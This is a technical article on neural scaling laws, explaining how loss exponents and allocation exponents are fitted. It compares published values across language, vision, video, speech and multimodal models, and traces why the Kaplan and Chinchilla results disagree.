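# Measured exponents of neural scaling laws in language, vision, speech and multimodal models

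## What a scaling exponent measures and how one is fitted

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. When researchers enlarge a network or train it on more data, its error usually falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the resource over several factors of ten. That power is the scaling exponent. Developers use scaling laws to forecast a large model's performance from the results of small ones, and to decide how to split a computing budget between a bigger network and more data. Published exponents range from about 0.04 to above 0.3. Much of that spread reflects which formula the researchers chose and how they fitted it, so two exponents are hard to compare without knowing the formula and fitting method behind each.

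The error is the loss, written L. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, on text it did not train on. Loss is measured in nats, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about one in seven, for the correct token.

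N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of training tokens (or images, or other examples), and C is the training compute in floating-point operations. For dense transformers, the standard design that uses every parameter to process every token, C ≈ 6ND. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) get the 6 by counting operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction requires one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, requires about four more operations. Their N excludes the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into vectors.

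### Three formulas and a coupled one

The simplest scaling law is a pure power law:

L = (N_c/N)^α

Here α is the parameter exponent and N_c is a constant. Kaplan and colleagues found α ≈ 0.076 for language, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a fall of about 5%. The law is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. N_c depends on the vocabulary and tokenization and has no fundamental meaning.

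A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it heads for zero and text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, but they saw no sign of their curves flattening and fitted no constant. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added one:

L = E + (N_0/N)^α

E is the irreducible loss, the level the curve approaches at unlimited scale, and the rest is the reducible loss. They interpreted E as an estimate of the data's entropy, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model, and the reducible loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. For text alone they kept the pure power law, because they couldn't meaningfully estimate E even with the largest language models then available.

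The third formula handles parameters and data together. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the additive law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The A term is the loss added by having only N parameters. The B term is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample, and β is the data exponent. The two terms do not interact, so going from N to 2N parameters lowers the loss by the same number of nats regardless of the amount of data.

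In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues they do interact:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α/β) + D_c/D]^β

With unlimited data, this reduces to the pure power law in N, and with unlimited parameters, to a pure power law in D with exponent β. When both are limited, extra parameters help less if data are scarce. Some recent work combines the two ideas. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) lists several papers that keep E but raise the sum of the A and B terms to an additional fitted power γ. The exponent to compare with other studies is then αγ, not α.

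The additive law is popular partly because it is easy to interpret, but it may be too simple. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted a separate curve in D to the Hoffmann data for each model size. The data exponents mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the additive law allows only one value for all model sizes. The separate curves had about a sixth of the additive law's squared error, but many more free parameters.

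### How a fit proceeds

To fit a scaling law, researchers first train models with different combinations of size N and data quantity D, and record each model's final loss. Hoffmann's team had over 400 runs, which is unusually many. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that most of those stating the number of points had fitted each law to fewer than 50.

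Next comes the search for the five numbers E, A, B, α and β. For each run, take the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss and call the difference r. The search minimises the sum over all runs of the Huber loss, a penalty defined as

r²/2 when |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) when |r| > δ.

The Huber loss counts small errors by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few failed runs cannot pull the whole curve towards them. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ, the threshold between the two, to 0.001, a very tight limit of about 0.1% of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between random seeds at roughly 0.02, or around 1% of a typical loss, so many of the errors in such a fit probably count linearly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a threshold fifty times larger, which brings the method close to ordinary least squares. Hoffmann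 and colleagues found that larger values of δ made the curve follow the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs badly.

The penalty has many local minima, so the result of the search depends on where it starts. The usual solution is to search from many starting points. Hoffmann and colleagues tried five starting values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B, for a total of 4,500 combinations. They ran L-BFGS from each combination and kept the best result. L-BFGS is an algorithm that reduces the penalty using its gradient and an estimate of its curvature.

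The law is hard to fit even with perfect data. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of a squared-error version of the penalty on a simulated, noise-free surface. The curvature was about 3.5 × 10^11 times greater in the steepest direction, which was mostly the exponents, than in the flattest, which was mostly A and B. An optimiser can therefore stop while A and B are still far from their correct values. Once α and β are fixed, however, the law is linear in E, A and B, so least squares gives those three exactly. Czech, Xu and colleagues therefore search over only α and β, which reduces the ratio to about 11.

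The last step is to compute error bars, usually by bootstrap. Researchers resample the runs with replacement and refit the law many times, and the spread of the fitted values estimates the uncertainty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did this 4,000 times on 240 runs recovered from a figure in the Hoffmann paper. The standard error was about 0.02 on each exponent and 0.03 on E, but 1,293 on B, which was estimated at 2,085. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) uses much the same method with 1,000 resamples, refitting each from the full set of starting points.

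A bootstrap measures the uncertainty that comes from which runs happened to be in the sample, but not from the choice of which sizes to include. Barkeshli and colleagues found their fitted parameters sensitive to that choice in nearly all cases. Curves that fit the data almost equally well can also give very different extrapolations. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves, both within 1% of the lowest possible penalty, whose estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss far beyond the training range differed by a factor of 75. On four real sets of runs, the estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146 among curves that matched the data at least as well as the one produced by the standard recipe. Only 28 of the 51 papers surveyed by Li and colleagues describe their curve fitting.

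### Allocation exponents are something else

The additive law also answers a practical question: with compute fixed at C, how large should the network be? Since C = 6ND, a choice of N fixes D = C/(6N), and the law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the A term and raises the B term, because fewer tokens remain affordable. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

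αA/N^α = βB(6N/C)^β

Collecting the powers of N gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)(C/6)^β. The best N therefore grows as C^a, with

a = β/(α+β),

and the best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). This a is the allocation exponent. It is a ratio of two loss exponents, and it carries no information about how fast the loss falls. If α and β are both 0.05, then a is 0.5. If both are 0.5, a is still 0.5, although the second network improves far faster.

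When N and D are chosen optimally for compute C, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and αβ/(α+β) is called the compute exponent. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, with α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, gives a compute exponent of 0.178 and an exponent a = 0.513 for the growth of the optimal N with compute. With ten times the compute, the optimal model therefore has about 3.3 times the parameters and is trained on 3.1 times the tokens, and its reducible loss is a third lower.

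Readers often confuse loss exponents with allocation exponents, and inconsistent notation makes this easier to do. Kaplan and colleagues report an allocation exponent of 0.73 alongside loss exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for compute. Henighan and colleagues use β for an allocation exponent of about 0.7. The symbol α_D means the data exponent in the Kaplan paper but the parameter exponent at a fixed D in the paper by Barkeshli and colleagues. Readers can avoid the confusion by checking the plot's vertical axis. If it shows the best model size, the slope is an allocation exponent.

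A study can also measure a without estimating a loss exponent. In the IsoFLOP method, researchers train models of different sizes at one fixed compute budget, fit a parabola to loss against log N, and take the parabola's lowest point as the best size. They repeat this at several budgets and fit a line through the minima on log-log axes. The method is popular because each step is simple, but it discards information. In simulations set up to suit the method, Czech and colleagues found that its estimates of the allocation exponent for data had about eight times the variance of estimates from a direct fit to the full law.

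### One curve, two very different exponents

The full equation from Besiroglu and colleagues is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Let D go to infinity, so that the last term vanishes. What remains is a curve in N alone, with a parameter exponent of 0.348 at every point. Its slope on log-log axes, the local slope, is another matter. Differentiating log L with respect to log N and dropping the minus sign gives

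local slope = α · (A/N^α)/L

On a log-log plot of loss against parameter count, the steepness of the curve at any point is the exponent multiplied by the parameter term's share of the loss, which shrinks as the network grows.

| Parameters N | Parameter term A/N^α | Loss L | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 0.796 | 2.613 | 0.106 |
| 10^9 | 0.357 | 2.174 | 0.057 |
| 10^10 | 0.160 | 1.978 | 0.028 |

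A straight line fitted on log-log axes to results from models between 10^8 and 10^9 parameters would give an exponent of about 0.08, even though the points come from a curve whose α is 0.35. The similarity to Kaplan's 0.076 suggests that Kaplan's figure may have arisen in the same way, but does not prove it, because the two studies differed in data, tokens and how they counted parameters.

The fitted exponent rises with the assumed floor. Using only the losses at 10^8 and 10^9, we get an exponent of 0.08 with a floor of zero, 0.14 with 1 nat, 0.22 with 1.5 nats, and 0.41 with 1.9 nats, a floor that is slightly too high. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a real fit, where changing the fixed value of E from 1.55 to 1.85 mainly rescaled the exponent, to about 0.3, and changed the other coefficients little.

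Exponents of 0.076 and 0.348 therefore measure different things. In a pure power law with exponent 0.076, halving the whole loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times the parameters. With an exponent of 0.348, halving the parameter term takes about 7 times the parameters. The total loss can still fall more slowly under the fit with the larger exponent. Starting from 10^9 parameters with unlimited data, a sevenfold increase in parameters lowers the total loss by about 8% under the refit and about 14% under the pure power law. Under the refit, no number of parameters could halve the total loss from there, because the floor of 1.82 is more than half the starting loss of 2.17.

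Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the irreducible loss, E, can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. When they left it out of a fit to six Pythia language models, each trained on 300 billion tokens, the exponent nearly halved and the squared error became almost ten times larger. The size of the understatement depends on how much of the loss is irreducible in the range studied; in the earlier example it is more than a factor of four. It is also unsafe to subtract a guessed E and fit a straight line to the remainder. They point out that this requires an extremely accurate value of E, which is often available only from the full fit.

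Under the additive law, if every model in a study was trained on the same amount of data, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β as parameter count grows. The fitted constant therefore overestimates E, the entropy of the text, by 0.13 nats with the refit's coefficients and 300 billion tokens. The parameter exponent is unaffected.

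## Published exponents for text, images, video, speech and mixed data

Two published exponents are comparable only if they come from the same kind of formula and the same measure of error. Kaplan's 0.076 was fitted without a constant and Hoffmann's 0.34 with one, so they shouldn't be ranked together. Values from the additive law can be compared with each other, as can values from pure power laws. An exponent from a curve in N alone is also comparable with the additive law's α if the curve includes a constant and data is plentiful.

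The units of loss do not affect the exponent, because switching from nats to bits, or from loss per token to loss per image, multiplies every loss by the same number.

An exponent for classification error cannot replace one measured on generative loss. Henighan and colleagues took models that generate 32×32-pixel images and retrained them to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. Above about 10^7 parameters, the generative loss was already close to its floor, but the classification loss and error rate kept falling along straight lines on log-log axes. Every value in the tables below describes the cross-entropy loss of models that predict tokens.

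The meaning of the data exponent also depends on how a paper defines D. Kaplan and colleagues use D for the size of the dataset, which may be repeated several times in training, while Hoffmann and colleagues use it for the number of training tokens, each used about once.

### Text

Kaplan's team used WebText2, a collection of about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They estimated the parameter exponent by training models of 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on the whole collection, almost to convergence. They estimated the data exponent by training a 36-layer network with about 700 million parameters on subsets of the collection, stopping each run when the test loss stopped improving. They then fitted the coupled law to both sets of runs, which left α at 0.076 and moved β from 0.095 to 0.103. The joint fit did not match the runs on the smallest subset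 of about 22 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 parameter updates. Losses on books, Wikipedia and other text followed nearly the same power of N, although every model had trained on WebText2.

Henighan and colleagues added results from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, and its smaller versions. The exponents were slightly lower, at 0.070 for parameters and 0.048 for compute. The drop could be a sign that the curve is starting to approach a floor, but it could also come from incomplete training, since the largest of these models had not converged.

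Hoffmann's runs covered larger models and much longer training. Their N includes the embedding parameters, and their loss is a smoothed training loss, which estimates the loss on unseen text because the runs almost never repeated training data.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the additive law to two newer sets of runs. The Farseer grid, from *Predictable Scale* (2025), has 404 combinations of model size and data. SK-Grid has 134 combinations, which Meta trained on 60% web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics. The team held out the largest models and longest runs from both sets to test the fit.

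| Fit | α | β | Compute exponent | Constant E | Loss measured on | N | D (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020, separate fits | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 | none | test text | 768 to 1.5 billion | 22 million to 23 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020, joint fit | 0.076 | 0.103 | – | none | test text | as above | as above |
| Henighan and colleagues, 2020, GPT-3 runs | 0.070 | – | 0.048 | none | test text | up to 175 billion | up to 300 billion |
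| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 1.69 | training text | 70 million to 16 billion | 5 to 500 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, 240 Hoffmann runs | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 1.82 | training text | as above | as above |
| Czech and colleagues, 2026, 217 Hoffmann runs | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.199 | 1.91 | training text | as above, C below 10^21 | as above, C below 10^21 |
| Videau and colleagues, 2026, Farseer grid | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.127 | 0.45 | validation text | 100 million to 6.4 billion | 1 to 512 billion |
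| Videau and colleagues, 2026, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.162 | 1.75 | validation text | 134 million to 4.9 billion | 316 million to 316 billion |

The first three rows count non-embedding parameters. For the five additive fits, the compute exponent is αβ/(α+β), calculated from the published α and β.

The three fits to Hoffmann's runs agree closely on α but not on β. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their α did not differ significantly from the original, but their β did (p about 0.0001). The original fit had a numerical fault, but β is uncertain even without it. Czech and colleagues got 0.459 by minimising squared errors in the loss, 0.443 by using the logarithm of the loss, and 0.408 with a Huber penalty. Based on these runs, β could reasonably be anything from about 0.37 to 0.46.

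Estimates of α from the newer grids are similarly sensitive to which runs are fitted. When Videau and colleagues refitted the additive law using only the low-compute runs (small models on any amount of data, and models of any size on little data), α rose from 0.27 to 0.39 on the Farseer grid and from 0.34 to 0.52 on SK-Grid. The fitted floor also rose, from 0.45 to 0.59 on Farseer and from 1.75 to 2.16 on SK-Grid. The shifts in α are many times larger than the error bars of about 0.01 that the team reports for α on the full grids. Like a bootstrap, those error bars don't account for the choice of sizes.

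Videau and colleagues prefer the law with the extra power γ. Multiplied by γ, its exponents are about 0.13 for parameters and 0.16 for data on the Farseer grid, and 0.23 and 0.20 on SK-Grid. All four are at most about two thirds of the additive values. These lower values deserve some weight because, on three SK-Grid models much larger than any in the fit, the average prediction error was 0.7% with the extra power and 5.2% without it. On the Farseer grid, the extra power reduced the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%, and on Hoffmann's runs the two laws predicted about equally well.

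The new law also lowers the estimated loss floor on the Farseer grid to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not believe the loss would fall that far. None of the runs comes near saturation, so the data cannot separate a slowly falling term from a constant.

*Predictable Scale* proposes a law in which the data exponent changes with model size. The law has nine fitted parameters and no single α or β to put in a table.

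### Images and video

Almost everything in this part comes from Henighan and colleagues, who trained the same kind of transformer on several kinds of data. They shrank about 10^8 web images to 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side and treated each red, green or blue value as a token. They also compressed 64×64-pixel images with a VQ-VAE, a network that replaces an image with a grid of codes from a fixed list. The video data were about 700,000 clips of 16 frames each, 100 hours in all. For mixed data, they joined a 32×32 image to a caption of up to 128 tokens, in either order. The image models ranged from about ten thousand to about a billion non-embedding parameters.

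| Data | α | Compute exponent | Constant E (from the fit in N) | Tokens per example | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 3.12 | 192 | 10^8 images |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 2.64 | 768 | 10^8 images |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 3,072 | 10^8 images |
| Images, 64×64 pixels as 16×16 codes | 0.13 | 0.11 | 3.99 | 256 | 10^8 images |
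| Images, 64×64 pixels as 32×32 codes | 0.14 | 0.12 | 3.07 | 1,024 | 10^8 images |
| Video, 16 frames of 16×16 codes | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 4,096 | 7×10^5 clips |
| Image after its caption | 0.16 | 0.15, both parts together | 2.0 | 3,072 | web image-text pairs |
| Image before its caption | 0.15 | 0.16, both parts together | 2.0 | 3,072 | web image-text pairs |
| Caption before its image | 0.037 | – | none | 128 | web image-text pairs |
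| Caption after its image | 0.039 | – | none | 128 | web image-text pairs |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.28 | varies | generated during training |

All these are test losses in nats per token.

The image exponents fall as resolution rises. Halving the reducible loss takes about 18 times the parameters for 8×8 images and about 200 times for 32×32 images. The compute fits show the same pattern. With one petaflop-day of compute (8.64×10^19 operations), the fitted reducible loss is about 4 nats per image at 8×8, 43 at 16×16 and 440 at 32×32. Reducing it to one nat per image would take about 1,900 petaflop-days at 8×8 and 2.7×10^26 at 32×32, if the fits held that far.

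Henighan and colleagues describe resolution as a way to vary the complexity of the data, but they do not test why the exponent falls. A plausible explanation is that an 8×8 image shows little more than broad areas of colour, while a larger image also shows edges, textures and parts of objects, which are predictable in principle but take many more parameters to learn. The loss floors fit this explanation. They fall from 3.12 to 2.20 nats per colour value, so an ideal model could predict each pixel better in a larger image.

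Sequence length alone poorly explains why the exponent declines for larger images. A 64×64 image compressed to 256 codes has a shorter sequence than a raw 16×16 image, yet its exponent is 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the raw image. The very small models also did unexpectedly badly on larger images, but this can't account for the decline, because any effect those runs had on the fits would have made the curves for larger images steeper.

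The floors for images are better established than those for text, because the image curves visibly flatten. For 16×16 images, Henighan and colleagues estimated the floor at 2,013 nats per image by varying the amount of data and at 2,023 by varying compute. For 8×8 images, the two estimates were 599 and 602. The 10-nat gap for 16×16 images is small next to the floor, but it is almost a quarter of the reducible loss at one petaflop-day.

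Video has an α of 0.24, much higher than the 0.13 for single images encoded in the same way, perhaps because each frame makes the next so predictable. The video exponent needs more caution, however, because the dataset holds only about 3 billion tokens. The estimated loss floor is also 1.01 in the parameter fit but 0.95 in the compute fit, and too high a floor would inflate α.

The exponents for captions are the lowest in the table. They come from pure power laws, so they are comparable with GPT-3's 0.070 but not with the image values beside them, and they are about half of GPT-3's value. The training objective weighted the image loss nine times as heavily as the text loss, which may have hindered learning of the captions.

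The mathematics row shows that a fitted constant need not be the entropy of the data. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so the entropy is zero, but the fitted constant is 0.28 in one case and 0.14 in the other. The test problems were harder than the training problems, and a model might keep making mistakes on them at any size.

The published exponents do not settle whether text improves faster or slower with scale than images. In the 2020 results, text appears to improve much more slowly, with an exponent of 0.070 against 0.13 to 0.24 for images. In the additive fits, text has the higher parameter exponents, at 0.27 to 0.35. With the additional power γ, the text values drop to 0.13 and 0.23, close to the two ends of the image range.

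### Speech and mixed data

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch on images and text together. The mix was 45% captioned images, 45% documents with images between the paragraphs, and 10% plain text. In their early-fusion models, one transformer processes image patches and text from the first layer. Late-fusion models first pass the image through a separate network. Both kinds produce only text, so the loss measures text prediction and is not comparable with Henighan's image losses.

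In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained 64 audio models, mostly on English speech with transcripts. A codec, a network that compresses sound, turned each second of audio into 100 tokens. One in eight of these tokens mainly captures what the speaker is saying, and the others capture details such as the voice. Manakul and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including one by Cuervo and Marxer (2024), used only the first kind. The exponents from those studies therefore apply to a much sparser sequence.

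| Fit | α | β | Compute exponent from α and β | Compute exponent without a constant | Constant E | N | D (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, early fusion, average | 0.301 | 0.335 | 0.159 | 0.049 | 1.90 | 0.3 to 4 billion | 250 million to 400 billion |
| Same models, plain text | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.161 | 0.042 | 2.22 | as above | as above |
| Same models, captions | 0.311 | 0.339 | 0.162 | 0.061 | 1.57 | as above | as above |
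| Same models, mixed documents | 0.297 | 0.338 | 0.158 | 0.046 | 1.97 | as above | as above |
| Shukor and colleagues, late fusion, average | 0.290 | 0.338 | – | 0.049 | 1.89 | as above | as above |
| Shukor and colleagues, sparse early fusion, average | 0.710 | 0.372 | 0.244 | 0.047 | 2.16 | as above, active parameters only | as above |
| Manakul and colleagues, audio and text | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.267 | – | 3.17 | 77 million to 4.2 billion | C/(6N), with C from 3×10^18 to 3×10^20 |

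All rows are losses on held-out data.

The dense models of Shukor and colleagues have an α of about 0.30 and a β of about 0.34, both within the range of the additive text fits. Both exponents are nearly the same for plain text, captions and mixed documents. α varied more with the training mix, from 0.25 to 0.33 across four mixes, while β stayed between 0.34 and 0.35.

The two compute columns show how much the exponent from a single study depends on the choice of formula. Shukor and colleagues compare their 0.049 with GPT-3's 0.048 and conclude that multimodal models scale like language models. The comparison is fair because neither fit includes a floor on the loss. But the same runs give 0.159 under the additive law, and comparing that value with 0.048 would wrongly suggest that adding images had tripled the rate of improvement.

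Two of the fits have an α of about 0.7, roughly twice the usual value. Neither is strong evidence of unusually fast improvement.

The first is the sparse model of Shukor and colleagues, a mixture of experts that uses only some of its parameters on each token. N counts only those active parameters, and the authors attribute the imbalance between α and β to the larger total number of parameters. The sparse models' floor is also suspect, at 2.16 compared with 1.90 for the dense models on the same test data. The entropy of the data doesn't depend on the network, so at least one floor is wrong, and a floor that is too high pushes the exponents up. Fitted without a constant, the sparse models have a compute exponent of 0.047, slightly below that of the dense ones.

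The second is the audio model, whose fitted law was tested directly. Manakul and colleagues later trained four models of up to 4 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, using up to 40 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. All four had lower losses than the law predicted, and the two largest had lower losses than it predicted for the best possible use of their compute. Under the published coefficients, the 4-billion-parameter model should have reached a loss of 3.26, only 0.09 above the estimated floor. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the true floor is lower or that the exponents change with scale. If the floor is lower, the fitted exponents of 0.684 and 0.439 are probably both too high.

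α is 1.91 times β for the sparse models and 1.56 times β for audio. Czech and colleagues label these ratios β/α in their text, but their appendix and the original papers show that they are α/β.

That appendix collects allocation exponents from 14 studies in fields including proteins, health records and Atari games. Dividing the allocation exponent for parameters by the one for data gives β/α, but not α or β separately. The ratio runs from 0.55 for the sparse multimodal models to 3.37 for models that fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. For web text it lies between 0.82 and 1.43, except for Kaplan's 2.70. A 2026 study by Tong and colleagues found 0.89 for language and 0.59 for vision, so as compute grows, the best vision model needs a larger share of the increase to go into data than the best language model does.

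## How to find out why two fits disagree

The first thing to check is whether both fits include a constant for the irreducible loss, since leaving it out can more than halve an exponent. If that doesn't explain the disagreement, the next is how each team counted parameters, and then how it trained its models, ran the fit, chose its runs and picked its formula.

Most of the evidence comes from one dispute over how the best model size grows with compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that it grows as C^0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly C^0.5. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would be 29 times larger by the first estimate and 10 times larger by the second. These are estimates of the allocation exponent a, which depends on the loss exponents α and β, so whatever distorts α or β usually distorts a too.

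### Counting parameters

Kaplan's parameter count N excludes the embedding tables, while Hoffmann's includes them. The difference matters mainly for small models. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show that if depth grows in proportion to width, the embedding parameters grow with the width and all the others with its cube. A network with N non-embedding parameters therefore has N + ωN^(1/3) in total, where ω is about 47,500 for Hoffmann's models. The tables make up about 96% of the total when N is 100,000, half when N is 10 million, and under 5% when N is a billion.

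Pearce and Song then used Hoffmann's law to simulate training curves for 20 models across Kaplan's size range, excluding embeddings from model size and compute. The allocation exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's coefficients and 0.78 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. When all parameters are counted, the same two sets of coefficients imply exponents of 0.46 and 0.51.

The exponent in the simulated relationship changes with model size, so the relationship isn't strictly a power law. With the second set of coefficients, Pearce and Song's formula gives a local exponent of about 0.76 for the smallest models, which rises to nearly 1 at around 2 million parameters and then falls towards 0.51. A straight line fitted to such a curve describes only the range it was fitted to. Real training runs support the simulation, though only at a very small scale. Five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters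 gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings included and 0.74 with them left out.

Parameter counting also affects loss exponents. Kaplan's exponent for loss against compute, before any adjustment for batch size, is 0.057. The laws that generated the simulated curves have compute exponents of 0.155 and 0.178, but a pure power law fitted to those curves gives 0.066 to 0.069. Leaving the constant out of the fit, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count and using small models together account for most of the threefold gap between Kaplan's exponent and those of the generating laws.

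Some errors in counting parameters barely change the fitted exponent α. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data and refitted the additive law each time. Multiplying every count by the same factor left α almost unchanged. When they instead shifted every count by the same amount, α rose from 0.199 with counts about 40 million too low to 0.481 with counts 40 million too high, while β stayed within its error bars.

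The difference comes from the logarithmic axis. Multiplying every N by c shifts all the points sideways by the same distance, so the slope stays the same and only the coefficient changes, from A to Ac^α. Adding 40 million nearly doubles a model of 42 million parameters but adds only 0.3% to one of 15 billion. The small models move to the right and the large ones barely move, so the same fall in loss happens over a shorter distance. Adding c to every N therefore makes the slope at a model of true size N steeper by a factor of (N + c)/N.

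Subtracting parameters from the count, for example by leaving out the embeddings, lowers α and therefore raises a. Kaplan's result differs from Hoffmann's in the same direction. With β at 0.37, lowering α from 0.481 to 0.199 raises a from 0.43 to 0.65.

An unclear parameter count can probably be ignored when the error is a similar percentage at every model size. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the sizes listed in Hoffmann's paper differ from those a standard formula gives for the listed architectures, by 3.6% to 15.2% across all 50 models. Refits with either set of counts gave no significant difference in any coefficient, presumably because the error acts much like multiplying every size by the same number.

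### Training setup

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) investigated the same dispute in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by training models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs on two collections of web text. They started from Kaplan's settings and changed them step by step.

| Settings | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
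|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Plus the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Plus a warmup that depends on model size | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Plus learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are close to 0.88, Kaplan's raw result. The better-known 0.73 includes a batch-size correction that Kaplan's team applied afterwards. Porian and colleagues also reproduced that figure, getting 0.717, by tuning the optimiser without fixing the last-layer and warmup problems.

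The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's compute estimate omitted this layer, so the estimate was too low by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. In Kaplan's models this layer shared its weights with the embedding table, so Porian's first correction and Pearce and Song's explanation largely concern the same omission.

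Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's lasted 3,000 updates for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At low compute, the best number of tokens for a small model was close to that figure or below it, so the model had to train for longer than it should have to get past the warmup. The low-compute optima used too many tokens and too few parameters as a result, and the best model size seemed to grow very fast as compute increased. Porian's team instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

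Batch size had a similar effect. At about 524,000 tokens per update, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size. They also had to lengthen the optimiser's running average of squared gradients at small batch sizes, where gradients are noisier.

Learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate during training, explains little of the disagreement, though Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed it as an explanation. Decay works best when it finishes as the run does, and they correctly noted that Kaplan's team had not matched it to the length of each run. Kaplan's schedule spread the decay over 131 billion tokens. At the compute budgets Porian's team studied, no optimal run lasted beyond 10 billion tokens, so the rate fell by less than 1.5%. But matching the decay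 to each run moved the exponent a only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached about 0.5 with no decay at all. Pearce and Song got a similar result with tiny models, where a was 0.49 both with a constant rate and with six separately decayed runs per model.

So learning-rate decay can't explain the disagreement over allocation. It can still explain a disagreement over loss, because it lowered the loss substantially in Porian's experiments, and the benefit grew with compute.

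Agreement between two loss curves is poor evidence that the studies behind them agree on anything else. In Porian's experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at low compute, but by very little at high compute. Kaplan's warmup and optimiser settings therefore make the loss curve too steep, while omitting the last layer's compute makes it too flat. These errors nearly cancel, so the curve with both errors almost coincides with the fully corrected one, even though the allocation exponent is about 0.85 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

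All three of Porian's corrections matter less as models grow, because the last layer becomes a small share of the compute, a fixed warmup becomes a small share of the run, and tuning has less effect. If two studies of multi-billion-parameter models disagree, something else is more likely to be the cause.

### The arithmetic of the fit

Hoffmann's team estimated the best allocation in three ways. Two gave about 20 training tokens per parameter at the compute budget of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model the team later trained at that ratio. The third was a fit of the additive law, whose published coefficients imply about 70. Three methods applied to largely the same runs shouldn't differ this much.

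Besiroglu and colleagues recovered their data from a figure. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour, to an accuracy of about 0.01. They left out five outliers. Their refit raised β from 0.285 to 0.366 and lowered the implied ratio to about 20.

In the original fit, Hoffmann's team averaged the Huber penalty over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging does not move the minimum, but it makes every change in the penalty several hundred times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it had converged. A lead author on Hoffmann's team confirmed this cause.

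An error bar far smaller than the number of runs could justify is a good reason to suspect the optimiser. The original paper gave a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that so narrow an interval would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had a little over 400. The bootstrap fits had also stopped early, so they all stayed near their starting values.

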